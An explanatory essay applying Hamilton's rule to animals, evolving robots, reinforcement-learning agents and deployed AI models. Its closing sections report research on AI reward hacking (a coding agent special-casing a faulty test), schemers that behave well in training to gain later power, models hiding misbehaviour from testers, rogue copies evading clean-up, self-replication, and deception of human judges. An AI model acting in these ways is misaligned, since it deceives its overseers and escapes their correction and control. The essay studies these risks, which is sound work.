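Male wild turkeys also court females together, and normally only the dominant male mates. Here the partners are relatives, usually brothers. In *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, Krakauer (2005) tested whether kinship could explain why the subordinate helps. He was able to estimate all three quantities in Hamilton's rule (Why Evolution Is True, *Readers wildlife photos*, 2018).

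According to Indiana Public Media's *Turkeys as wingmen*, male turkeys that courted alone averaged less than one offspring during the study, while dominant males with a partner averaged about seven. The subordinate gives up the offspring he would have had alone, so his cost, c, is at most 1. The dominant male has seven offspring instead of at most one, so his benefit, b, is at least 6. For full brothers, rb is therefore at least 0.5 × 6 = 3, well above c. For half-brothers it would be at least 1.5, which still exceeds c. The subordinate has fewer offspring and his brother has more, so the act is altruism, and the benefit to his brother can explain it.

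This calculation uses solitary males to estimate how the partners would have done alone. That may be reasonable, because a male may court alone only because he has no living brother to help. But if solitary males are weaker birds, each partner could have done better alone than a solitary male does. If each partner would have had x offspring alone, the benefit of helping is 7 − x and the cost is x. Selection then favours helping between full brothers as long as 0.5(7 − x) is greater than x, which means that x must be below about 2.3. The true figure could therefore be more than twice the estimate from solitary males without changing the result.

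It is less certain that the subordinate is an altruist than that selection favours his helping. If he is so weak that he would have had no offspring alone, he loses none by helping and isn't an altruist in West and colleagues' table, although selection would favour helping even more strongly. Helping would also be mutual benefit if it gave him more than a one-in-seven chance of eventually taking his brother's place and fathering seven young of his own, because he could then expect to gain more than the one offspring he gave up.

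DuVal compares the turkeys and the manakins with ruffs, in which both males of a displaying pair mate with the females they attract. The three kinds of courtship look similar, but subordinate turkeys gain through a relative, subordinate manakins gain later in life, and subordinate ruffs gain immediately.

### A bacterium that hunts in packs

Biologists don't yet know whether group hunting in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is altruism or mutual benefit. The cells release enzymes and other substances that kill prey cells and break them open, spilling food that any nearby cell can absorb. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, argues that the answer depends on how the amount of food rises with the number of contributing cells.

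Biologists have usually assumed that each contribution adds the same amount. Suppose ten cells share food equally, and a cell that releases enzymes loses 1 unit of fitness but produces food worth 5 units. The cell gets 0.5 back and loses 0.5 overall, so the act is altruism. It can spread only if the cell's average relatedness to the other nine is above one ninth.

But the prey may die only when enough cells contribute enzymes. Suppose it takes four, and each of the ten cells then gets food worth 5. If exactly three others are contributing, a fourth cell gains a net 4 by joining in, so the act is mutual benefit. A fifth contributor loses 1 and helps nobody. If every cell contributes with the same probability, contributing is mutual benefit on average when that probability is between about 22% and 46%, and altruism when it is higher or lower. Selection can maintain some contributors in such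 a population even if the cells are unrelated.

Khan doesn't claim that the second version is correct. Biologists haven't measured how often cells live off other cells' enzymes during a hunt, or whether a hunt needs a minimum number of contributors. Single cells can sometimes kill prey alone. Higher density helps the bacteria grow on some prey but makes little difference on others, so the classification could vary with the prey. Relatedness is also hard to guess, because the cells in a small patch of soil can be genetically diverse.

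Another behaviour in the same species is much easier to classify. When food runs out, the cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. About one cell in ten becomes a tough spore, three in ten remain as rods around the edge, and the other six die and release nutrients that help the spores to form. A cell that dies this way has no later offspring, so its death is altruism if it could have survived and reproduced.

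Hunting and fruiting body formation may not be independent. Khan points out that mutations in several genes for the early stages of fruiting body formation also make the bacteria worse at hunting. If the same genes control both, a mutant that released fewer enzymes during the hunt might also lose its chance of becoming a spore. The fitness effects of releasing enzymes would then include what happens after the food runs out, and an experiment that ended with the hunt could get their sign wrong.

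## Robots and learning agents with a fitness set by the experimenter

In a simulation, researchers can set how much fitness an individual loses by helping, which biologists can seldom measure exactly in animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, did so for small foraging robots and let their controllers evolve for 500 generations. Other researchers have since built Hamilton's rule into agents that never reproduce, and the four labels are harder to apply to those agents.

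### Robots that could share their food

Eight robots, each a few centimetres long, moved around a 50 cm square arena with eight food items. When a robot pushed an item to the arena's one white wall, it could keep the reward of c points or share it. If it shared, it got nothing, and the seven other robots split b points equally.

A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot. Two outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot shared. A gene set the strength of each connection. The researchers chose the genes at random in the first generation, when the robots shared about half of the few items they delivered.

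Waibel and colleagues simulated the robots because they could not breed real ones for hundreds of generations. In earlier work they had found that controllers evolved in simulation behaved similarly in real robots. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. After ten one-minute trials, the program picked genomes for the next generation with a probability proportional to each robot's score, and occasionally mutated or recombined them.

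The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the groups. Groups of eight identical robots had an r of 1, groups of eight randomly chosen robots had an r of 0, and groups of seven clones and one outsider had an average r of 0.75. Mixtures of three types gave values close to 0.5 and 0.25. The robots looked alike and had no memory, so they couldn't favour their own clones. The researchers combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b. One ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the positive values of r. They ran 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations.

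Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will be favoured when a robot's clones gain more points than the robot gives up. If a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one is worth 4, split equally among the other seven robots in the group, c/b is 0.25. In a group of six clones and two outsiders that differ from each other, the average robot has 3.75 clones among the other seven. When it shares an item, those clones gain about 2.1 points in total for the 1 point it gives up. In a group with three robots of one type, three of another and two of a third, the average robot has 1.75 clones. They gain exactly 1 point in total, so sharing makes no difference to the spread of its genes.

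The robots evolved as the rule predicts. Whenever r was greater than c/b, they ended up sharing most of their food, and whenever it was smaller, they shared very little. Mutations kept the level of sharing from reaching 0% or 100%, but it came closer to those limits the further r was from c/b. When r and c/b were equal, the average level of sharing didn't differ significantly from the initial 50%. Sharing also varied far more between populations in that case, as expected if only chance was changing it.

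*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast between the two extremes of relatedness. Robots that always worked beside a clone evolved to help it often. Robots with random partners evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less than they would have by accident.

However, Waibel and colleagues' scoring made a violation of Hamilton's rule unlikely. A shared item was worth the same whether or not the other robots shared theirs, so the effects added up without synergy. Van Veelen showed in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) that the rule holds for any pattern of grouping when effects are additive.

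The experiment could test whether complicated genetics would upset the prediction. Waibel and colleagues examined moderate mutations in two of the treatments. In both, more than 40% of the mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. Hamilton had assumed slow selection, and mutations with effects this large can violate that assumption, but the rule still predicted when sharing would evolve.

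Martin Nowak, a prominent critic of Hamilton's rule, objected that the study gives no evidence about whether the rule works for real organisms (MIT Technology Review, 2011). He was right that a biologist can't learn from robots the fitness costs and benefits of helping in meerkats, or whether those effects are additive. But Waibel and colleagues also concluded that the principle applies to artificial organisms with heritable properties, and Nowak's objection doesn't challenge that conclusion.

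### Points that turn into copies

Hamilton's labels apply literally to these robots because the program copied controllers in proportion to their scores. A robot scoring 20% above average could expect 20% more copies than average. Points therefore measured direct fitness, and a robot that gave up c points to benefit its group was an altruist in the same sense as a worker ant. All 1,600 robots competed for places in the next generation, so the secondary effects of any one gift were tiny.

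In Waibel and colleagues' experiment, a robot's score was the points it kept plus the points it received from others, with no weighting by relatedness. They call this score "inclusive fitness", which is not what Hamilton meant by the term. Relatedness affected evolution only through who was in each group, because robots with a gene for sharing received more points when their neighbours also carried it.

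The labels still depend on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the act. Waibel and colleagues call it selfish for a robot to keep the reward for an item. Compared with sharing the reward, keeping it leaves the robot with c more points and the others with b fewer, so the label fits Hamilton's table. Compared with leaving the item on the floor, keeping the reward takes no points from the others, although they have one fewer item to find.

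An earlier experiment by the same researchers makes the baseline more important. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone or large ones together. A small token earned 1 point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned 1 point for every robot in the group. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, reports that with only large tokens present, the robots evolved to push them together. When both sizes were present, related robots still pushed the large tokens, but unrelated robots evolved towards pushing the small ones.

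A hypothetical robot can push two small tokens in the time it takes to help with a large one. If no small tokens are within reach, helping earns the robot 1 point instead of 0 and is mutual benefit. If two are within reach, helping earns it 1 point instead of 2, and the same push is altruism.

### A reward that includes other agents' payoffs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, designed a reward that depends partly on how well an agent's "relatives" do. They assign each agent a genotype, which is just a string of numbers. The similarity of two agents, h, is the share of positions at which their strings match, so 1111 and 1110 have an h of 3/4. When two agents play a game,

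inclusive reward = own payoff + h × other agent's payoff.

The researchers illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between 1111 and 1110. In the version below, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Each cell shows the agent's own payoff, then its inclusive reward.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2; 2 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5 | −1; −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25 |
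| **Agent defects** | 3; 3 − ¾ × 1 = 2.25 | 0; 0 |

An agent's own payoff is always 1 higher if it defects, but its inclusive reward is 1.25 higher if it cooperates, so there is no longer a dilemma. Cooperating changes the inclusive reward by hb − c, which is positive when hb > c. This is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. If cooperating gave the partner only 1.2, hb would be 0.9, and even agents this similar would get a higher inclusive reward by defecting.

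Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward on 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. Each agent learned separately how to treat each opponent, without seeing the opponent's genotype. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the others. If c/b were 0.4, for example, an agent would cooperate with the 41 of its 63 opponents that matched it in at least three of the six genes. When the reward was only an agent's own payoff, all the agents defected.

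In a second experiment, the agents couldn't tell their opponents apart, so each had to treat them all the same way. The researchers arranged 64 agents in eight communities, gave each community its own three-gene genotype, and varied how often links connected agents from different communities. Each agent had nine links on average.

If agents from different communities are a tenth as likely to be linked as agents from the same community, about five of an agent's nine links are within its community, and its average similarity to its neighbours is about 0.75. If all links are equally likely, only one of the nine is within the community, and the average falls to 0.49. Cooperating with everybody is therefore worthwhile when b/c is above about 1.3 in the first network and above about 2 in the second. Rosseau and colleagues did find more cooperation when the communities were more separate and when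 b/c was higher. They also found some cooperation without the inclusive reward, so that reward can't explain all of the cooperation.

Similarity (h) in this system differs from relatedness because the researchers don't compare it with the population average. The average similarity among the 64 agents is 0.5, so an opponent that matches an agent in three of six positions has a relatedness of 0 by the formula used for spite. The agent still increases its inclusive reward by giving up 1 unit of reward if that opponent gains more than 2. An opponent with no matching genes has a relatedness of −1 but an h of 0. Since h is never negative, an agent can't increase its inclusive reward by giving up reward to harm another, unless the harm benefits a third agent.

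### Progress towards a goal as fitness

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted to know when a robot should take a risk or give way for the good of its team. They measure a robot's fitness by its progress towards a goal. Relatedness becomes the importance of the other robot's task (w<sub>j</sub>) divided by the importance of the robot's own (w<sub>i</sub>):

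r<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>j</sub>/w<sub>i</sub>.

If one robot's task has an importance of 1 and another's has an importance of 4, the first robot's relatedness to the second is 4, and the second's relatedness to the first is 1/4. In Hamilton's 1964 model, relatedness never exceeds 1. Here the first robot should give up 3 units of progress to give the second robot 1 unit, even though their combined progress falls by 2 units.

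In Butler and Egerstedt's example, two robots have to swap places. Each heads straight for its goal, but the robots also repel each other at close range, so they meet head-on and get stuck. The researchers then limit each robot to movements whose benefit to the other robot, multiplied by relatedness, is at least as large as the cost to itself. If the two tasks are equally important, this limit breaks the deadlock. If the red robot's task is more important, the blue robot backs away from its own goal until they can get around each other, and then takes the longer detour.

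Butler and Egerstedt admit that the cost and benefit in this example have different units. When the blue robot changes its velocity, its own rate of progress changes immediately, but the red robot's doesn't change until the blue robot has moved and altered the repulsion between them. The cost is therefore a rate of progress, while the benefit is how quickly that rate changes, rather like a speed and an acceleration.

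When cost and benefit have different units, the choice of time unit can decide whether a robot gives way. With a relatedness of 1, a cost of 2 units per second and a benefit of 1 unit per second per second, the benefit looks too small. In minutes, the cost is 120 and the benefit is 3,600, so the robot should give way. Biologists don't have this problem because they count both cost and benefit in offspring.

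Later in the paper, Butler and Egerstedt fix the mismatch by measuring both effects as changes in the rate of progress, which requires an estimate of how fast a robot's own commands are changing. They then prove that, if effects between robots are mutual and all the robots obey the rule, the team's total, with each robot weighted by importance, satisfies their condition for approaching its goals. As with inclusive fitness, the proof relies on the total being the same whether one adds up the effects each robot causes or those it receives.

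They also simulated eight robots and gave one robot's task an importance of a million, another's a thousand and the rest 1. The other robots kept out of the way of the robot with the most important task, and some moved away from their own goals to do so.

Related projects apply Hamilton's rule to other kinds of success. In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure success by a robot's safety margin and give a robot more weight as it gets closer to its limit, so the relatedness of two robots can change from moment to moment. In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule*, Karam, Lin and colleagues (2025) treat whole teams as the actors and recipients, and robots as the resource they exchange. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) adds a learned policy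 for choosing among the exchanges that the rule allows.

### A prediction and an instruction

Waibel and colleagues used Hamilton's rule to predict what selection would produce. Their program contained no instruction to compare r with c/b. A robot could still share when r was below c/b, but it would on average leave fewer copies of its genes. If such robots had taken over the population anyway, the prediction would have been wrong.

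Rosseau and colleagues, and Butler and Egerstedt, use Hamilton's rule as an instruction to the agent. If an agent defects when hb is greater than c, it has failed to learn, which isn't evidence against the rule. Rosseau and colleagues correctly report that their results match the rule, but the match follows from how the reward is calculated. The experiment confirms that the agents learned to maximise that reward. The genotypes affect behaviour only through the reward, so there is no gene for cooperating that could become more or less common.

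Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, are explicit about this use and call the rule a "decision-making template". Their robots explore an area with hazards, and each robot has a value to the team. A robot adds the other robots' success to its own, weighted by their value divided by its own value. If its own success is u₁ and its value is 15, and a teammate's are u₂ and 40, it maximises

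u₁ + (40/15)u₂.

One agent maximises u₁ + (40/15)u₂, and its teammate maximises u₂ + (15/40)u₁. Multiplying the first expression by 15 and the second by 40 gives 15u₁ + 40u₂ in both cases. Both "altruists" are therefore maximising the same team score, which the engineers could have written down without mentioning relatedness.

The method still seems useful for sharing out risk among robots. In simulations with four robots, the less valuable ones did more of the dangerous exploration, and the team covered the map about as well as when each robot maximised only its own success. These results are not evidence about how altruism evolves.

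### Two scores for one act

In the game between 1111 and 1110, the same act gets a different label depending on whether one counts payoffs or rewards. The table shows what happens when 1111 switches from defecting to cooperating.

| What is counted | Effect on actor | Effect on partner | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | +3 | Altruism |
| Inclusive reward | −1 + ¾ × 3 = +1.25 | 3 − ¾ × 1 = +2.25 | Mutual benefit |

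Switching back to defecting reverses all the signs. It counts as selfishness when classified by payoff and as spite when classified by inclusive reward, even though the defector's own payoff goes up. The blue robot's retreat is similar in that it reduces the robot's progress towards its goal but can increase the weighted total that the robot must consider under the rule.

Classifying such an act requires choosing a success measure, the quantity that stands in for fitness. The argument for using the agent's own payoff is the same as for scoring animals by direct fitness, because if the partner's gain counts towards the actor's score, no act is classified as altruistic. The argument for using the reward is that it determines which behaviour the agent learns, whereas a learning agent can have a very low payoff without becoming rarer.

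For the foraging robots, the same score measured what a robot gave up and determined which controllers survived. Rosseau and colleagues' agents have a payoff, which better measures who sacrifices something for whom, and a separate reward, which better predicts what they will do next.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to let agents reproduce in a game world with limited food and water. Offspring would inherit their parent's genotype, with occasional mutations. Under two of the three proposed rewards, an agent would benefit from every additional living agent that shared some of its genes. Such an agent might give up one offspring so that an agent with half of its genes could have three more. Weighted by genetic similarity, the three are worth 1.5 and the lost offspring is worth 1, so the agent would learn to do this. The act would be altruism if fitness were counted in offspring, and it would make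 the agent's own genotype rarer.

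## What could stand in for fitness in trained and deployed AI models

Most AI models have no single score like the foraging robots'. A developer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, then runs many copies of the finished network for customers and later replaces it with a new version. Reward shapes the network during training, but customers and managers decide its future after that, and they may never look at the reward.

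Several quantities could take the place of offspring in Hamilton's table. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a test from the geneticist Richard Lewontin that helps to sort them. Natural selection needs three things: individuals that vary, later individuals that resemble earlier ones, and variants that spread at different rates. A quantity plays the part of fitness if it determines how fast variants spread, so a score that merely records how well something went does not qualify.

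| Success measure | What lasts or gets copied | What varies | What decides which variants spread | Selection or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in a training episode | Nothing, by itself | Attempts at a task | The training program, if it uses the reward to change the weights | Score that can drive selection |
| Influence over later behaviour | Learned patterns inside a network | The patterns | How much training strengthens each one | Selection without reproduction |
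| Retention and reuse | Models, designs and training data | Versions and rival products | The choices of developers and customers | Selection by people |
| Autonomous copying | Whole running systems | Weights, prompts or memories | How many working copies each system makes | Selection, if copies inherit the differences |
| Success at an assigned goal | Nothing | Results | Nothing, unless somebody acts on the results | Score |

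The third row covers more than copying files. Hendrycks argues that later versions only need to resemble earlier ones, and gives web browsers as an example. People stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge. Edge is based on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product.

Copying isn't enough for the fourth row either. Most computer viruses copy themselves many times, but the copies don't mutate, so the viruses hardly evolve.

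### How a pattern gains influence in training

The second row comes from the behavioural selection model, which the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen described in December 2025. It treats an AI's decisions as the joint product of many patterns, where a pattern is any computation inside the network that affects what the AI does. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot more likely to reach for rubbish when it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that pattern. A pattern's influence is how much it is responsible for the AI's actions. Researchers could in principle estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the AI's choices change.

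Mallen predicts which patterns will control an AI after training by working out what each pattern would make the AI do and what would result. A pattern does well if one result is that the pattern itself has influence later.

His main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a grade from a reward model, a second AI that judges the answer. The numbers below are invented. The task has ten tests, including a faulty one that only incorrect code can pass. The reward model gives an extra point to code with confident comments.

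| Pattern | Tests passed | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Write correct code, with a special case for the faulty test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Do whatever raises the reward | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The developer wants the first pattern, but training strengthens the third one most.

Reward and influence are separate measures, though they usually rise together. Suppose a pattern leads a model to try to raise the reward recorded in a log file. The pattern gains influence if the model does this by passing tests, but not if the model edits the file and leaves the reward used in training unchanged.

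A more ordinary case comes from a limit in some training methods that stops one update from changing the probability of an action by more than about 20%. Once an update reaches that limit, extra reward doesn't strengthen the action further. An agent that gives up 2 points it didn't need to reach the limit loses reward, but its patterns end up as strong as if it had kept them.

A pattern's influence is closer to fitness than reward is, because influence determines what the AI does next. But patterns don't have offspring; training strengthens some and weakens others inside one network, which is more like forming habits than breeding. That makes it hard to distinguish a pattern's direct fitness from its indirect fitness, and Hamilton's classification depends on that distinction.

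### Fitness-seekers

Animals such as long-tailed tits don't try to maximise their fitness, but Mallen's model allows for an AI that aims at fitness or at something that directly causes it, such as reward. He calls such an AI a fitness-seeker.

Two other kinds of AI could do equally well in training. A schemer wants something that it can get only by having influence later, such as long-term power, so it behaves well in training to gain that influence. A kludge has several narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together happen to earn a high reward. All three might produce the same code and get the same 14 points.

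Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from a group that works on AI safety, divides the first kind further by what the AI is after:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the whole task it is working on.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, with later ones counting for less.
- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the AI that does the work after training, even if it has to give up reward.

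An "honest test" could separate a reward-seeker from a deployment-influence seeker. The developer truthfully offers the AI a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed environment, knowing that the AI may realise it won't be deployed if it accepts. A reward-seeker accepts if it believes the developer, while a deployment-influence seeker refuses. If the offer is worth 10 points, the AI that refuses loses 10 points measured by reward but gains measured by influence on deployment, much as a helper at the nest gives up chicks this year for a better chance of inheriting the territory.

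Trained models are unlikely to fit these descriptions exactly. Training can strengthen only what a model has tried, and Mallen thinks many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have been rewarded. He has since said that the selection model leaves out reflection, which may matter more than selection. An AI that thinks about its own aims could change them, and copies that share a memory store could pass the changes on.

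Developers also test a model before release, and retrain or discard it if they dislike the results. This adds selection by people to selection by reward. It should remove models that misbehave visibly, but Redwood Research warns that it may leave those whose misbehaviour is hard to see.

### Would competition make models selfish?

Hendrycks expects selection between models to produce selfish ones. He defines an AI's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and argues that companies and armies will keep whichever agents work best. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law helps, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build altruistic agents, selfish ones will outcompete them.

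His definition of "selfish" is broader than Hamilton's. It includes nepotism, so a worker ant that raises her mother's brood would be selfish by his definition, though she is the standard example of an altruist in Hamilton's. He also says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, whatever its intentions. The AI gains copies and the person loses a job, so this counts as selfishness only if success is measured differently for the actor and the recipient. Hamilton counted offspring for both.

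In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from the evolution of wild animals in most of these respects. Rival companies borrow each other's ideas, so lines of descent mix. New versions may differ greatly from old ones. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

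Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, where the breeder decides which traits help an animal reproduce. Breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce, and this strong selection has made dogs docile. Pit bulls are an exception because some breeders wanted aggression towards other animals (Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*). If customers want obedient AI, a competitive market can favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AIs that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision.

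This seems right as a criticism of the step from competition to selfishness. In Hamilton's terms, an agent that gets more customers by serving them well is mutually beneficial, however competitive the market is. But the criticism doesn't deal with the example of the two companies, because the buyers of the second agent are also breeders, and they want an agent that doesn't get caught.

### Breeders and ecosystems

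In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and their control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystems, because these have appeared even in very simple digital ones. In Tierra, for example, parasites evolve among small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Hamilton's labels apply directly to these programs, so a parasite that makes more copies of itself at its host's expense is selfish.

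Their main objection to the comparison with dogs is that animal breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, such as coat colour, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this makes AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. The summary also warns that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it. For example, if a clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary rogue copies but only half of those that hide, a population of 1,000 ordinary copies and 10 hidden ones shrinks to 10 and 5, raising the hidden copies' share from about 1% to a third.

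Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents, since a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent may be able to run code and open accounts. His reply about the Darwin Gödel Machine is stronger. Müller and colleagues see this system of self-rewriting coding agents as a step towards an ecosystem, but people chose the coding tests that decide which agents produce successors, so Boudry still considers it breeding.

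The two sides also disagree about openly available models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think this situation resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry points out that dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders with different aims. If a platform selects chatbots that keep users hooked, he blames the platform's pursuit of profit, as one would blame a tobacco company rather than the cigarette.

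That is a fair account of the cause, but Hamilton's table classifies behaviours by their effects, regardless of who does the selecting. A chatbot that gains customers by making them worse off is +/− whether an ecosystem or a marketing department favoured it. The developer's intentions matter more in deciding whether to call a behaviour "cooperation", since a developer who keeps a model because it helps people is deliberately selecting for the benefit to the recipient.

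Boudry published a shorter version of his criticisms in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by what it does and may miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and a million runs after release should produce about ten failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies.

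Those experiments show that copying is no longer the obstacle, but they don't yet amount to selection. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the ability to copy did not come from evolution but makes an ecosystem possible. To judge whether a system can "become a lineage", Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether it can copy itself, whether changes persist in the copies, what produces new changes, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud servers or robots.

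In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry raises an objection that applies to all the measures in this dispute. Biological deception serves the deceiver's genes, whose future depends on the outcome. He says a deployed language model has no such stake because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But he argued earlier that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive. If so, deception does affect propagation, at least for the patterns that retraining weakens. Retraining works only against deception that somebody has noticed.

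### When AI designs its successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies AIs that design their own successors while people decide which ones to run. Like animal breeders, people can choose only among the variants they are given, but these variants come from the AIs' designs instead of mutation. In this theory, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

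In this model, a program with high fitness can be outcompeted by one with lower fitness. If program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 2 and always designs copies of itself, B's lineage can outgrow A's.

| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 |

Harris therefore measures long-term success by a lineage's average growth per generation, which he calls its lineage exponent. Here it is 1 for A and 2 for B. An act that raised a program's fitness from 2 to 3 but spoiled its designs would look like a gain for one generation and a loss from the second onwards. West and colleagues' lifetime rule would not count the later loss.

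Fitness needn't rise over time in this model either, because programs can design successors worse than themselves. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only further copies of itself and so keeps a good design from being lost by chance.

Harris applies this result to deception. Suppose human judges allocate computing power, and a program's fitness is its real capability plus whatever it gains by misleading them. A program with a capability of 6 that gains nothing from deception has a fitness of 6. A program with a capability of 5 that gains 3 from deception has a fitness of 8, so it spreads faster despite being less capable. Under Harris's assumptions, including that the two traits evolve independently, both eventually reach their maximum. He suggests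 allocating computing power by objective tests instead. Programs might still learn to exploit the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour misleading the judges.

Harris's model supports part of each side in the earlier dispute, because people control the fitness of every program, as Boudry would want, and deception still spreads. The model can't fill in Hamilton's table because the programs don't interact, so the fitness effect has a sign for the actor but none for a recipient among the other AIs. Harris mentions altruism towards kin as a subject for later work.

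### One act under each measure

The choice of measure matters. In an invented example, two agents are working on separate parts of a program, and one stops to fix a bug in the other's code. As a result, it loses 2 points of reward and its teammate gains 5.

| Success measure | Actor | Teammate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own reward | −2 | +5 | Altruism |
| Number of customers, if customers keep helpful models | 50 → 60 | 50 → 65 | Mutual benefit |
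| Number of customers, if customers look only at individual reward | 50 → 45 | 50 → 60 | Altruism |
| Autonomous copies, if reward doesn't affect copying | 0 | 0 | None |
| Success at finishing one's own part on time | Falls | Rises | Altruism |
| Success at finishing the whole program on time | Rises | Rises | Mutual benefit |
| Total reward of a single policy that controls both agents | +3 | No separate teammate | None |

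(A policy is the trained network's way of choosing actions, and one policy can control many agents.)

The second and third rows describe the same act by the same agents, and the difference comes entirely from the customers. Customer numbers can also hide competition between the models. If the developer can afford to keep only one of the two, raising one model's chance of surviving lowers the other's by the same amount, so they cannot both benefit.

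If influence stands in for fitness, the label depends on how training uses the reward. If each agent trains separately on its own reward, the 2 points lost weaken the actor's pattern of fixing other agents' bugs. The 5 points gained strengthen whatever the teammate was doing at the time, perhaps asking for help. Fixing the bug then counts as altruism if the recipient is the teammate's pattern of asking for help.

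Some training methods compare each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts, which builds in D. S. Wilson's comparison with group mates. Suppose the two agents are among four whose rewards are compared this way. The act raises the average by 0.75, so the actor's relative score falls by 2.75 and its teammate's rises by 4.25. The two bystanders' relative scores each fall by 0.75, although their rewards are unchanged. These changes add up to zero, as they did when a fixed number of nest sites limited a population. Judged by relative scores, the act is altruism towards the teammate and spite towards the bystanders.

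The same comparison can reward sabotage. If an agent gives up 1 point of reward to reduce each of the other three agents' rewards by 5, the average falls by 4 and the agent gains 3 points relative to it. The act is spite when measured by reward but selfishness when measured by relative score, and training would strengthen it. Redwood Research mentions this possibility, though the attempts being compared normally run separately and would first need some way to affect each other.

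Influence is the best of these measures for predicting what an agent will learn, but retention is better for predicting which models will be in use next year. Individual reward is the easiest to measure and shows who gave something up, but like success at an assigned goal, it predicts little unless something else depends on it. The sign of an effect under any of these measures also depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

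### Are copies relatives?

The last row of the table assumed that one policy controls both agents. This is common, since a company may run thousands of copies of one model working together. The bug fix is altruism between clones if the copies are separate individuals, but if they are one individual, it isn't a social act, because the actor and the recipient are the same.

Relatedness seems to favour the first answer. Suppose half of the agents competing for work are copies of model A and the rest are copies of an unrelated model B. By the formula used for spite, a copy of A has a relatedness of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1 to another copy of A and −1 to a copy of B. A copy of A that gives up 2 so that another copy of A gains 5 then satisfies Hamilton's rule. But if every agent is a copy of A, the formula becomes 0/0, so relatedness is undefined and selection has no variation to act on.

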